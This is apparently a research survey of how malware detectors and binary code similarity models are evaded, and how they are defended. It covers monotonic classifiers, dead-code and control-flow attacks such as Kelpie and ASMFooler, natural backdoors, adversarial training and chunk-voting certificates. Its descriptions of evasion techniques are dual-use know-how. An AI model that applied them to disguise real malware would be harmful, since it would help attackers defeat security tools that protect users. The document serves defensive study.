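Defending against more changes can also produce more false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that earlier classifiers had far more false alarms after retraining on altered files. Its method represents a PDF file as a tree of parts and requires the classifier to withstand only changes within a small distance on that tree. This keeps false alarms low while making evasion harder.

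Gimenez and colleagues instead chose 40 features by hand whose values would be hard to lower without the source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They also included signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. A monotonic model can treat such signs as evidence of malice, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving them.

### Combining features before scoring

Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, a neural network that learns from examples which features attackers can change. Suppose an attacker can replace one function for opening files with an equivalent one. The count for the first function falls by 1 and the count for the second rises by 1, so the change in the two features is

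δ = (−1, +1)

A monotonic model that used the first count directly might lose evidence, but a new feature that adds the two counts would not change.

ERDALT starts with a linear layer L, which calculates weighted sums of the original features. Training pushes L(δ) towards being zero or more, in every output, for every known change δ. A monotonic network then scores the result. If an attacker makes several known changes in a row, linearity gives

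L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

None of the inputs to the monotonic network has decreased, so the malice score cannot decrease either. The proof assumes that the designer knows every change an attacker can make, that each change affects every program's features in the same way, and that training satisfies the condition for every change. Gimenez and colleagues therefore claim only empirical robustness for ERDALT.

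Gimenez and colleagues trained the models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs and tested them on malware from 550 other families. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on unaltered files and the share of those 200 programs that no attack could disguise. Except where noted, the models used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

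| Detector | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer with an ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Random forest, easily lowered features removed | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2% | 100% |

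Making the ordinary network monotonic reduced both its robustness and its accuracy. EMBER includes proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content, so the guarantee did not apply. The linear layer corrected much of this. ERDALT was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, but its AUC was 4.5 points below that of the boosted trees, the most accurate unprotected model.

A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. Gimenez and colleagues discarded every feature that had decreased in any of their example attacks and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. None of the attacks succeeded against it, and its AUC was only 1 point lower than that of a random forest trained on all the features. This is good evidence for choosing features by how attackers can change them, but weaker evidence for ERDALT's more complicated design.

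All these protections were trained on 1,033 altered files, and the attacks seem to come from the same toolkit as those files, so a new type of change could have a different effect. Even for these attacks, zero successes in 200 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 1%.

### Keeping the strongest evidence

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that many Android malware detectors effectively add up the contributions of an app's features, so enough harmless features can cancel out the malicious ones. The paper's detector, MalSets, instead keeps only the strongest contribution.

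MalSets turns each feature into a list of numbers, one for each kind of evidence. It then takes the largest value in each position across all the app's features, so adding a feature can raise a value but never lower it. For example, if one feature gives (5, 0) and the attacker adds another that gives (1, 3), the result is (5, 3).

This is not sufficient on its own. If the final score were the first number minus twice the second, the addition would still lower it from 5 to −1. MalSets therefore also requires the final step to be monotonic. For a set of features S and an added set o, this gives

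score(S ∪ o) ≥ score(S)

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained it on apps from 2021 and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detector each month with 400 newly labelled apps. Their attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the whole model and used Pierazzi and colleagues' method.

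None of the five attacks ever evaded MalSets, whereas the strongest attack evaded the same design without the monotonic final step 96.5% of the time. With that step, the F1 score fell from 48.1% to 38.4%. The table compares this drop with those of other detectors that Herzog and colleagues made monotonic. None of the monotonic versions in the table was ever evaded.

| Design | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 | Share of F1 lost |
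|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

These scores are low partly because only about one app in ten was malicious. Even so, a detector that reported every app as malware would have an F1 of about 17%, and the monotonic version of DeepDrebin scored lower than that. Complete resistance to an attack is therefore not enough to make a detector useful. The evasion rate also leaves out malware that the detector missed before the attack.

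MalSets probably lost less than the others because it can use features that did not appear in its training data. It uses a text model to convert any feature's name into numbers, so it doesn't need a fixed list. The other detectors used a list of 10,000 features. Herzog and colleagues' figures suggest that, for 32% of the malware, some harmless app had every listed feature that the malware had. A monotonic detector must score that app at least as high as the malware, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the app. With all features available, the share of such malware fell to 3%.

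Whether the loss is worth it depends on how common attacks are. When Herzog and colleagues altered every malicious app and included the altered apps in the monthly updates, the F1 of the version without the monotonic step fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. It fell to 30.3% when the attackers also tried to keep their apps from being chosen for labelling. If F1 fell linearly as attacks became more common, MalSets would be the better choice only when attackers altered more than half of all malware under the stronger attack, or more than about 85% under the milder one. This rough estimate suggests that if a detector already learns from attacked files, the monotonic step is worth adding only when attacks are common.

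### Whether attackers can remove features too

Meng and colleagues argue that their results challenge the assumption behind monotonic classification, because their attack could remove features as well as add them. The attack worked on compiled files without the source code, and about two in five of its edits were removals, which a detector that withstands only additions would not have covered.

Supporters of monotonic classifiers reply that attackers mostly add content. Herzog and colleagues call additive attacks the main threat in the research literature and trace them to 2005, when Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could evade filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Microsoft says attackers routinely add clean features to malware. Additions alone could fool Cylance's product.

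The two sides are partly describing different features. Meng and colleagues hid the connection between an instruction and a symbol, but they could not rename a symbol that the system needed to load the program. This fits Gimenez and colleagues' view that imported functions are hard to remove without the source code. It is therefore harder to hide a function from a detector that checks a program's imports than from one that looks for named calls in the disassembly.

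Meng and colleagues' experiment is also limited as evidence about malware. They removed signs of an author's style from contest programs, and did not report running the altered files. They also did not try an attack that could only add features, so the 41% doesn't show that removals were necessary. But their methods for disguising calls do not depend on whether a program is malicious, so malware authors may be able to use them too. Herzog and colleagues accept that features can sometimes be removed, but they did not test this, and they regard removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

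A monotonic detector therefore seems worth having against attackers who can only add content, which is often the easiest change to make. It needs a separate test against attackers who can rewrite code. ERDALT's approach could cover some removals, for example by counting equivalent functions together. But if an attacker disguises a call so that the tool cannot tell which function it reaches, a total of all calls would stay the same and be little help in working out what the program does.

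### Why authors are different

Monotonic scores do not solve the same problem for authorship. Suppose a classifier gives Ann two points for each call to a function she favours, and Bob two points for each call to one he favours. Ann's program has three calls to her function and one to Bob's, so she leads 6 to 2. If she adds three more calls to Bob's function, she still has 6 points but Bob has 8, so the classifier wrongly names Bob even though both scores are monotonic.

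No choice of scores can prevent an attacker from changing an authorship classifier's answer by adding features. Suppose the classifier attributes one program to Ann and another to Bob. An attacker could start with either program and add features until it had at least as many of each feature as either original. If additions could never change the answer, the classifier would have to attribute the resulting file to both Ann and Bob, although it can name only one author. Malware detection avoids this conflict because a file that contains both harmless and malicious code is malicious.

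The same conflict affects any tool that must choose one compiler from a list. A designer could instead ask a separate question about each author, such as whether Ann wrote any part of the file. A monotonic score would then stop Ann from hiding by adding other people's code. But anyone could frame her by adding code in her style, and adding more code later could not clear her.

Meng's classifiers label each block separately, so adding blocks in Bob's style would not hide Ann's. But the tool might list Bob as a second author, so an analyst would need to check whether the blocks attributed to him ever run and whether the program needs them.

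## How neural models of code fail when the code is rewritten

A designer who picks features by hand can check what each one measures and how easily an attacker could change it. A neural model of code learns its own features as unlabeled numbers, so nobody can check them in the same way. Researchers can instead rewrite code without changing what it does and see whether the model's answer changes. They have done this most thoroughly with function similarity models.

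### From a function to a vector

The vector that a function similarity model computes for a function is called an embedding. The model usually compares two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

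Real embeddings have many entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an analyst's query has the vector (3, 4), the same function built with another compiler has (4, 3), and an unrelated function has (5, 0). The query's similarity is 0.96 with its other version and 0.60 with the unrelated function, so the tool lists the other version first. If someone rewrites the query so that its vector becomes (5, 1), its similarity with the other version falls by only 0.06, to 0.90, but its similarity with the unrelated function rises to 0.98, so the tool lists the unrelated function first.

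*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the models into sequence-based and graph-based families. Sequence-based models such as SAFE and jTrans process the instructions in order. SAFE first replaces memory addresses and large constants with placeholders, then turns each instruction into a vector and combines the vectors. Graph-based models such as Gemini start from the control-flow graph. Gemini describes each block in the graph by eight numbers, including how many arithmetic instructions it contains, and a neural network combines these numbers along the connections between blocks.

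Training gives matching functions similar vectors, called embeddings, even when different compilers produced them. These versions may share few instructions, but they do the same job, so researchers hoped the embeddings would capture what a function does. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) compare this hope to the success of word embeddings, which led to rapid progress in language processing.

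Compilers change code in a limited number of ways. They rarely add calculations whose results the program never uses, or branches it can never take. So a model can learn to ignore the differences between compilers without learning what the code does.

### An attacker who can only submit queries

In 2025, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues attacked eight models in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*. They compiled functions from eight open-source projects using two compilers and two optimisation levels, which gave four versions of each function, and put these into pools. A pool of 128 contained the four versions of 32 functions. Each model ranked the whole pool for a given query, and the researchers looked at the top ten.

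In an untargeted attack, the attacker tried to push all four versions of the query function out of the top ten. In a targeted attack, the attacker tried to bring all four versions of some other function into the top ten. The attacker saw only the similarity scores. In each round, the attacker removed one instruction at a time to find where the score was most sensitive, tried several changes at those places, and usually kept the one that helped most. The attacker could swap independent instructions, split a block, add a branch that never runs, or add instructions whose effects are undone afterwards.

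The table gives the share of correct versions in the top ten before and after the untargeted attack, and the success rate of the targeted attack.

| Model | Found before attack | Found after untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trex | 95% | 4% | 55% |
| GMN | 94% | 3% | 65% |
| SAFE | 94% | 2% | 65% |
| BinFinder | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| PalmTree | 90% | 3% | 64% |
| jTrans | 81% | 4% | 45% |
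| Zeek | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| Gemini | 71% | 7% | 48% |

On average, untargeted attacks succeeded 95.81% of the time and targeted attacks 57.06%. These averages include partial successes, so an attack that moved two of the four versions counted as half a success. The attacks moved all four versions in 92.76% of untargeted cases and 39.88% of targeted ones.

The untargeted average also includes the roughly 14% of versions that the models would have missed without an attack. Meng and colleagues had excluded such errors from their success rates. For targeted attacks, about 7% of the wanted versions were already in the top ten before the attack, since some will land in the first ten of 128 places by chance.

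Imitation is harder with a larger pool of functions. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 57% with 128 functions to 34% with 512 and 25% with 1,000. Hiding became slightly easier, and untargeted attacks succeeded 98% of the time with 512 functions. A database of known vulnerable functions may contain thousands of entries, so Capozzi and colleagues expect hiding to be easier still in practice.

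The average query had about 100 instructions, and a fully successful untargeted attack added nearly 250 more. Capozzi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Gemini, SAFE and jTrans with a penalty for changing the function's length. The table shows the average success rate and the average number of instructions added by fully successful attacks. The last row is calculated from their figures for unaltered queries.

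| Penalty | Untargeted success | Instructions added | Targeted success | Instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 206 | 53% | 145 |
| Mild | 77% | 32 | 28% | 19 |
| Strong | 25% | 20 | 10% | 6 |
| No attack | 18% | 0 | 8% | 0 |

Under the strong penalty, the attack hid few functions beyond those the models would have missed anyway. It could still hide most functions under the mild penalty by adding about a third to their length.

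Generating one altered function took about 26 minutes on average, but an attacker who knew what type of features the model used could work faster. Chen and colleagues, whose attack required this knowledge, used explanation methods to choose where to make changes, which sped up this step by as much as 12.71 times. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks in almost all settings.

Capozzi and colleagues also tested each model on functions altered to fool the other seven. The untargeted attacks transferred well, with an average success rate of 62%. But random changes of the same kinds succeeded 50% of the time, so much of this success required no knowledge of any model. Targeted attacks hardly transferred, with an average success rate under 10%, compared with 7.5% for random changes.

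All these figures come from tests in which Capozzi and colleagues altered a disassembled representation of each function and gave it straight to the model, without building a new file. They argue that an attacker could make the same changes in assembly code before building the program. That is plausible, but they did not test whether a disassembler would then recover the altered function correctly.

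### Short patterns that cause false matches

Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data so that a particular pattern in the input triggers a wrong answer. In 2023, Zhang, Tao and colleagues used an attack called PELICAN to show that unpoisoned models can have similar weaknesses. These natural backdoors can arise when an ordinary training set happens to link a pattern with one answer.

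PELICAN searches a model's internals for natural backdoors, which are instructions that cause a wrong answer when inserted into a function. According to Capozzi and colleagues, it was tested on models that name functions, models that identify compilers, and three models that compare functions (Gemini, SAFE and Trex). PELICAN needs full access to a model, so its results are better evidence that natural backdoors exist than that an outsider could find them.

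An attacker who can only submit queries can also find short patterns that fool a model. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ASMFooler, a testing system they built, to cause false matches in BinShot, a transformer model that processes a function's instructions in order. They chose ten target functions and tried to make 10,366 unrelated functions match them. They modified each unrelated function by adding instructions that never run, choosing them one at a time from the kinds of instruction in the target.

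With at most 20 added instructions, the success rate ranged from 61% to 98% across targets and averaged 79%. With at most 40, the average was 97%, and for one target every attempt succeeded. The successful attacks added 14.75 instructions on average.

Uhm and colleagues put the added code at the start of the function because language models tend to give more weight to the beginning of their input. They then estimated how much each instruction contributed to BinShot's output. In one example, four of the original instructions counted against the match before the attack and in favour of it afterwards. These instructions were unchanged, but the code added in front of them had changed how the model processed them.

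The same altered functions had less effect on other models. Trex, also a transformer, wrongly accepted about 14% of the matches, while the graph-based Genius accepted about 3%. Uhm and colleagues do not give error rates for the unaltered functions in this comparison, so the models might have made some of these errors without the alterations.

### Imitation without access to the model

Although targeted attacks transfer poorly, Sauger and colleagues found that an attacker who cannot query a model can still imitate a chosen function. Their attack, Kelpie, requires no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker needs only the source code of two functions, one to disguise and one to imitate.

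Kelpie first adds blocks that never run, until the disguised function's control-flow graph has the same shape as the target's. It then adds instructions so that the mix of instructions in each block resembles the mix in the target's matching block. In blocks that do run, it adds only instructions whose results the program will not use.

Sauger and colleagues made about 10,000 altered functions from popular open-source projects and tested them on eight classifiers. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier matched the altered function with its target and no longer matched it with the original. They also tried each stage separately (an ablation). The table gives the success rates.

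| Model | What it uses | Graph only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeek | chains of dependent instructions | 16% | 12% | 74% |
| Asm2Vec | instructions along sampled paths | 7% | 36% | 55% |
| GMN | pairs of control-flow graphs | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| jTrans | instructions and jumps | 17% | 8% | 36% |
| Trex | instructions, after training on program runs | 2% | 13% | 34% |
| CLAP | as jTrans, plus written descriptions of code | 24% | 21% | 32% |
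| GGSNN | control-flow graphs | 38% | 19% | 32% |
| HermesSim | graphs of control, data and side effects | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| Average | | 15% | 19% | 40% |

For five of the eight models, the full attack's success rate was higher than the sum of the two stages' separate rates. The difference was greatest for Zeek, which each stage alone fooled in under 20% of cases and the full attack fooled in 74%. GGSNN was the only model that the full attack fooled less often than a single stage did. Copying the graph alone fooled it in 38% of cases, and adding the second stage reduced the rate to 32%.

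Kelpie probably works without queries because it copies the target's graph and instruction mix, which many models measure. An attack tuned to one model, by contrast, can exploit quirks that other models may not share.

Sauger and colleagues also scrambled the functions with Obfuscator-LLVM, a widely used tool that makes code harder to analyse. The classifiers often failed to recognise the scrambled functions but almost never matched them with a chosen target. A developer who tests a model only against ordinary obfuscation will therefore learn little about the risk of imitation.

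In a more practical test, Sauger and colleagues took 60 functions with known security flaws and disguised each as its repaired version. Between 24% and 35% passed as repaired, depending on the model. With VulSeeker, a tool trained specifically to find vulnerable functions, 26% passed.

Some of the general models did poorly at this task even without an attack. Zeek's area under the ROC curve was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and Trex's was 0.68, so their results are weak evidence about Kelpie. The results for Asm2Vec, HermesSim and VulSeeker are more informative because these models separated flawed from repaired functions almost perfectly before the attack.

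Kelpie needs a target with at least as many loops and branches as the function the attacker wants to disguise, although the attacker can choose a larger target or split the function up. The experiments also used only functions that make no system calls (requests to the operating system), which are common in malware.

### The disagreement over control-flow graphs

Studies seem to disagree about whether using control-flow graphs makes a model safer. Uhm and colleagues tested six models on 620 binaries, which they altered in eight ways to produce 9,565 versions. When they moved blocks within the file, the share of true matches that BinShot recognised fell from 97% to 4%. The graph-based models were much less affected. Genius's share fell from 95% to 91%, and Gemini's from 91% to 86%.

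Control-flow flattening reversed this result. It makes each block return control to a central switch, which determines the block to run next. Genius fell from 95% to 28% and Gemini from 91% to 29%, while BinShot held up comparatively well.

Moving blocks changes the order of the instructions but not the connections between blocks, so a graph-based model receives nearly the same input. Flattening replaces those connections but keeps much of the code inside the blocks, which BinShot can still recognise.

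Uhm and colleagues found that a smaller change had a similar effect. They added up to 100 bytes at the start of each function. In one version, the added instructions ran but cancelled one another out, which lengthened the first block without changing the control-flow graph. SAFE, BinShot and Asm2Vec recognised far fewer matches, while Genius and Gemini were hardly affected. In the other version, a jump skipped the added instructions, which gave the graph an extra block. Genius and Gemini now did worse, and Asm2Vec was affected least, probably because the paths it samples follow the jump past the unused code.

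Wang and colleagues, who developed a method called δCFG, concluded that similarity models should rely less on graphs. Sauger and colleagues report that Wang's team found that a function's graph depends partly on the compiler, and that giving the graph less weight improves a model. This finding concerns differences between compilers, which Uhm and colleagues excluded from their comparisons by using pairs that differed only in the change they were testing.

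In Kelpie's ablation, copying the target's graph fooled HermesSim only 1% of the time and Trex 2%. The attack left the original instructions in place, and both models relied on them enough that it usually failed. It also had a harder goal than flattening, which only has to make a function's graph unfamiliar to hide it. To imitate another function, an attacker has to make everything the model uses match that function.

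These findings are compatible. Using the graph helps a model when someone rearranges the code but keeps the connections, and hurts it when a compiler or an attacker changes the connections. Whether to include the graph therefore depends on which changes the tool will have to handle and whether the model has other evidence when the graph is wrong.

A model's design can also make it immune to some changes. Gemini counts the instructions in each block, so swapping two of them within a block does not change its input. Capozzi and colleagues' successful untargeted attacks on Gemini included no such swaps. Nearly half of the changes in those attacks were added branches that never run, so immunity to swaps did not make Gemini hard to attack.

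### Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

Capozzi and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models on ordinary code are often the least robust. Their evidence for this is weak for untargeted attacks, because every model found only 2% to 7% of the correct versions after the attack, and a difference of a few points matters little when all the models have failed.

The models differ more under targeted attacks. Across the eight models, the share of versions found before the attack correlates with the targeted success rate at about 0.7, so the more accurate models tended to be easier to steer. Sauger and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their eight models, which had to find functions compiled at a different optimisation level. The models that did this best tended to resist imitation in the search test, with a correlation of about −0.55, and HermesSim was both the best at the ordinary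 task and the hardest to fool. Eight models are too few to establish either pattern, and together the two studies give no reason to expect a reliable link in either direction.

The same model can also do well against one attack and badly against another. Zeek was the hardest model to fool with a targeted attack in Capozzi and colleagues' tests, but the easiest in Sauger and colleagues'. Both teams used reimplementations of Zeek, and they measured success differently, which may explain part of the difference. BinFinder's designers chose its features to withstand obfuscation, and only 23% of the untargeted attacks made for other models fooled it, the lowest rate among the eight models. When Capozzi and colleagues aimed the attack at BinFinder itself, it succeeded 94% of the time.

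Capozzi and colleagues also tested Catalog1, a much simpler tool that has no learned model and compares short runs of raw bytes. Before the untargeted attack, it found 69% of the correct versions, nearly as many as Gemini. Afterwards it still found 60%, whereas no neural model found more than 7%. The researchers think their changes were poorly suited to altering what Catalog1 measures, so an attack designed for it might do better. Catalog1 had little advantage against imitation. Targeted attacks on it succeeded 43% of the time, slightly less often than on jTrans or Gemini but much more often than on Zeek.

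A developer therefore has to measure robustness separately from accuracy, using an attack aimed at the model being tested. The developer should report the pool size, the amount of code added and the result for unaltered queries, since each can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

### Testing the whole tool

These results depend largely on how the code is processed before it reaches the neural network. Asm2Vec's resistance to skipped code comes from how it samples paths. SAFE's placeholders hide some changes to constants, and errors in finding function starts also affect the results. Uhm and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the whole processing chain, so a test that feeds altered vectors or graphs directly to the network can miss both weaknesses and strengths.

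Some models limit the length of the functions they accept. BinShot accepts 256 instructions per function and SAFE 512. Trex accepts 250 tokens, and one instruction can use several of them. Genius and Gemini have no limit. Uhm and colleagues point out that a limit restricts how much an attacker can usefully add. But it may also help the attacker. If BinShot cuts off whatever exceeds its limit, 100 instructions added at the start of a long function would take up 39% of the input and push the end of the function past the limit.

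Testing the whole tool can also expose effects that are hard to predict from its design. Uhm and colleagues combined instruction swaps, substitutions and register changes, and Gemini's recognition rate fell from 89% to 55%. Gemini counts types of instruction, so most of these changes should have little effect on it, and substituting instructions during compilation had reduced the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Because the experiment combined the changes, it cannot show which one caused the drop, or whether the changes also affected the disassembly.

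### Following the data

Different instructions can sometimes replace each other only in certain contexts. Uhm and colleagues give the example of "mov rax, 0" and "xor rax, rax". Both set the register rax to zero, but the second also changes the processor's flags, which record facts about recent results. The two are interchangeable if no later instruction uses those flags before another overwrites them. To determine this, a tool has to trace data flow, meaning which instructions use the results of which others.

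Sauger and colleagues conclude from their ablation that future models need better analysis of data flow and of whether the program will still use a value. Before comparing functions, a tool could in principle use such analysis to remove the instructions that Kelpie adds to working blocks, because the program never uses their results. The blocks that Kelpie adds would be harder to remove, because it guards them with a condition that is always false, which a compiler cannot work out in advance.

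The evidence that data flow makes a model more robust is mixed. HermesSim, which represents control, data and side effects in one graph, was the most resistant of the models Sauger and colleagues tested, though Kelpie still succeeded against it in a quarter of cases. Zeek also uses data flow but was the least resistant. It divides each block into chains of dependent instructions, so it may miss how data moves between blocks. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of data flow by adding it to an otherwise unchanged model.

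Symbolic execution works out what a function would compute for many inputs at once. Capozzi and colleagues expect their changes to have little effect on it, but they consider it too slow for searching real collections because the number of possible paths grows so quickly. An analyst might still be able to run it on the few matches at the top of a list. That could expose a function that imitates another, but it would not recover one that an attacker had pushed out of the list.

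## Retraining on attacks and proving robustness

A successful attack produces a working file that the model gets wrong and whose correct label is already known, so a designer could add such files to the training set. Meng and colleagues list this kind of retraining, with a modified loss function, among the uses of their attack, but they report no experiment on it. A random forest isn't trained by gradually reducing a loss, so a designer would probably have to add the altered programs and grow a new forest. The evidence on whether retraining helps comes from malware detectors and function similarity models.

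### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's internal settings, written θ, to make its loss small. The loss L(f(x, θ), y) measures how far the network's output for a file x is from the correct label y. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 20% gives 1.61.

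Adversarial training also counts the loss on an altered version of each file. In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, applied it to MalConv, the byte-based detector described earlier. They look for the θ that minimises the sum, over all training files, of

λ × max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) × L(f(x, θ), y)

The maximum is taken over every x′ in P(x), the set of files that the allowed transformations can make from x. The weight λ, usually 0.5, sets the balance between altered and ordinary files.

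Suppose the detector gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malicious, and gives two altered versions 70% and 20%. Their losses are 0.11, 0.36 and 1.61. The last version has the maximum loss, so the file contributes (1.61 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.86 to the sum. Training then changes θ to reduce the sum. Afterwards the other altered version may have the highest loss, so the search for the maximum has to start again.

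### What the search costs

For an image, a few steps along the gradient usually give a reasonable approximation to the worst case. For a binary, every candidate has to be a working program. Lucas and colleagues used three attacks that meet this condition:

- The replacement attack changes instructions in place, for example by swapping two registers or reordering independent instructions.
- The displacement attack moves blocks of code elsewhere, connects them with jumps, and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
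- The appending attack adds bytes at the end of the file.

The first two attacks come from *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021), which adapted tools that defenders use to make each copy of a program different. Both attacks go through a program function by function, try a random change, and keep it only if it moves the file's representation in a direction that increases the model's loss.

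In the earlier work, the replacement attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data needs 220,000 altered files, which would take about 31 years on one machine at that rate. The researchers cut this to between one and ten days by fixing slow code, running more than 140 attacks at once, and stopping each replacement or displacement attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200. The training therefore used weaker attacks than the worst case.

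### What retraining stopped

Lucas and colleagues then attacked the retrained models for up to 200 rounds, using 100 malicious programs the models had not seen. In the best case, the displacement attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%. The table gives more typical figures after a full pass through the training data. The rows for displacement and replacement average four models trained with different numbers of rounds. The last column is the share of unaltered malware detected when the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files.

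| Trained on | Displacement succeeds | Replacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appending | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training a model on displacement attacks also helped protect it against replacement attacks, perhaps because both rewrite code, but training on replacement attacks gave almost no protection against appended bytes. Training on all three protected it well against each.

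Training on weak attacks provided most of the benefit. A single round of displacement during training cut the displacement attack's success to 30%, and ten rounds cut it to about 10%. Training on files that could grow by only 1% also protected the model against displacement attacks that could add 5%. But the changes used in training had to be chosen to mislead the model. Training with random displacement reduced the attack's success only to 78%, and training with random replacement gave no protection.

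Lucas and colleagues also trained a model on files whose most influential bytes they had overwritten without keeping the program intact. These files could not run, so they would not count as valid attacks, but they were still useful for training. Training on them reduced the success of displacement to 67% and of appending to 54%, although detection of ordinary malware fell to 86%.

Training on stronger attacks could make the model worse. When the appending attack could add up to 5% during training, the model's detection rate on unaltered malware fell to 17%, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

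Even the successful versions became worse at detecting unaltered malware. The model trained on all three attacks missed about 9% of it, compared with 4% for the original model. The formula given earlier for overall accuracy also works for detection rates. If displacement were the only attack in use, the retrained model would detect more malware overall than the original only if attackers altered more than about one malicious file in fifteen.

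### Retraining function similarity models

Results for function similarity are less encouraging. Sauger and colleagues retrained three of the models that Kelpie, their imitation attack, had fooled. They applied Kelpie to 5,000 training functions and trained each model for five more passes, using batches that were half altered functions and half ordinary ones. The table gives Kelpie's success rate in a search test, calculated from the changes they report. An attack counts as a top-ten success if the target appears in the top ten results and the original function doesn't, and the same rule applies to first place.

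| Model | Top ten, before | Top ten, after | First place, before | First place, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 39% | 5% | 26% | 2% |
| HermesSim | 18% | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Zeek | 65% | 41% | 22% | 9% |

GMN improved a great deal. HermesSim recognised altered functions as versions of the originals much more often, but it still ranked the imitated function highly, so the attack put that function in first place more often than before. According to the paper's text, about 25% of attacks on HermesSim still succeeded, which does not match the paper's own table.

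After retraining, Zeek resisted more attacks but may have become a worse model. Sauger and colleagues report that its area under the ROC curve fell by 0.56 and describe its output as almost random. They cannot have measured that drop from its score under attack, which started at only 0.10. They may have measured it from the 0.85 that Zeek scored on unaltered functions, which would mean that retraining ruined its performance on those functions.

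The test was also fairly easy for the retrained models, because Kelpie imitated functions from the same collection in training and testing. An attacker who imitated functions from outside that collection might do better.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Lucas and colleagues' tests were adaptive in one respect, because they ran each attack afresh against the retrained model, using that model's own gradient. So the models had not merely memorised old altered files. But the attacks made the same kinds of changes as in training, and a real attacker could choose others.

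The researchers tried this with an existing tool that makes different changes, such as renaming or adding sections and breaking the file's checksum. The model trained on all three attacks classified 49% of the resulting files correctly, compared with 23% for the original model, so some protection carried over. Because some of the tool's changes occasionally break programs, some of the misclassified files may not have been usable attacks.

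Other defences have similar gaps. A defender can stop the appending attack by replacing every byte that never runs with a zero before classifying the program, but Lucas and colleagues point out that an attacker could make it hard to tell which bytes run. Converting each program to a standard form, such as the equivalent version that comes first in byte order, can undo the replacement attack, but it is slow and requires knowing every transformation the attacker might use. Hiding a random 25% of the code from the model reduced the displacement attack's success rate from 86% to 65%, but also cut the detection of ordinary malware from 96% to 56%.

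The 2021 paper describes a failed defence by Fleshman and colleagues, who had restricted the weights in a malware detector's last layer to values of zero or more so that adding content to a file could not make it look more benign. The restriction works for a model with a single layer, but in a deep network, added bytes can reduce a value that reaches the last layer. The restricted network was as vulnerable to an existing attack as an ordinary one.

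The same paper found defences that stopped over 80% of evasion attempts, but its researchers expected adaptive attackers to get past them and recommended adding detection methods that do not use machine learning. The field's history supports their caution. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences in 2020.

A defence that has faced only older attacks is, for practical purposes, untested, because those attacks were not designed to get around it. If they fail, the defence may be strong, or it may only have removed the particular weakness they used. For example, when Bundt and colleagues retrained XDA, the tool that finds where functions start, the retraining helped against known misleading bytes but much less against newly found ones.

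### Voting on pieces of a file

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. Defenders therefore don't have to guess what the next attack will be. Monotonic classifiers offer this kind of guarantee against added content. Another approach limits how much any one part of the file can influence the answer.

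The simplest version, which Saha and colleagues proposed for malware detectors, cuts the file into chunks of fixed size, classifies each chunk separately and takes a vote. Suppose a file of 10,000 bytes gives 20 chunks of 500 bytes, of which 14 vote "malicious" and 6 "harmless". An attacker overwrites one continuous patch. In the worst case, every chunk that the patch touches changes its vote to "harmless". If the patch touches k chunks, the result is

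14 − k against 6 + k

The file remains "malicious" as long as k is at most 3. A 600-byte patch can touch at most three chunks, by covering the end of one, all of the next and the start of a third. The vote is then at least 11 to 9 for "malicious", whatever the patch contains. The guarantee holds for patches of up to 1,001 bytes, because a longer patch could touch a fourth chunk and produce a tie.

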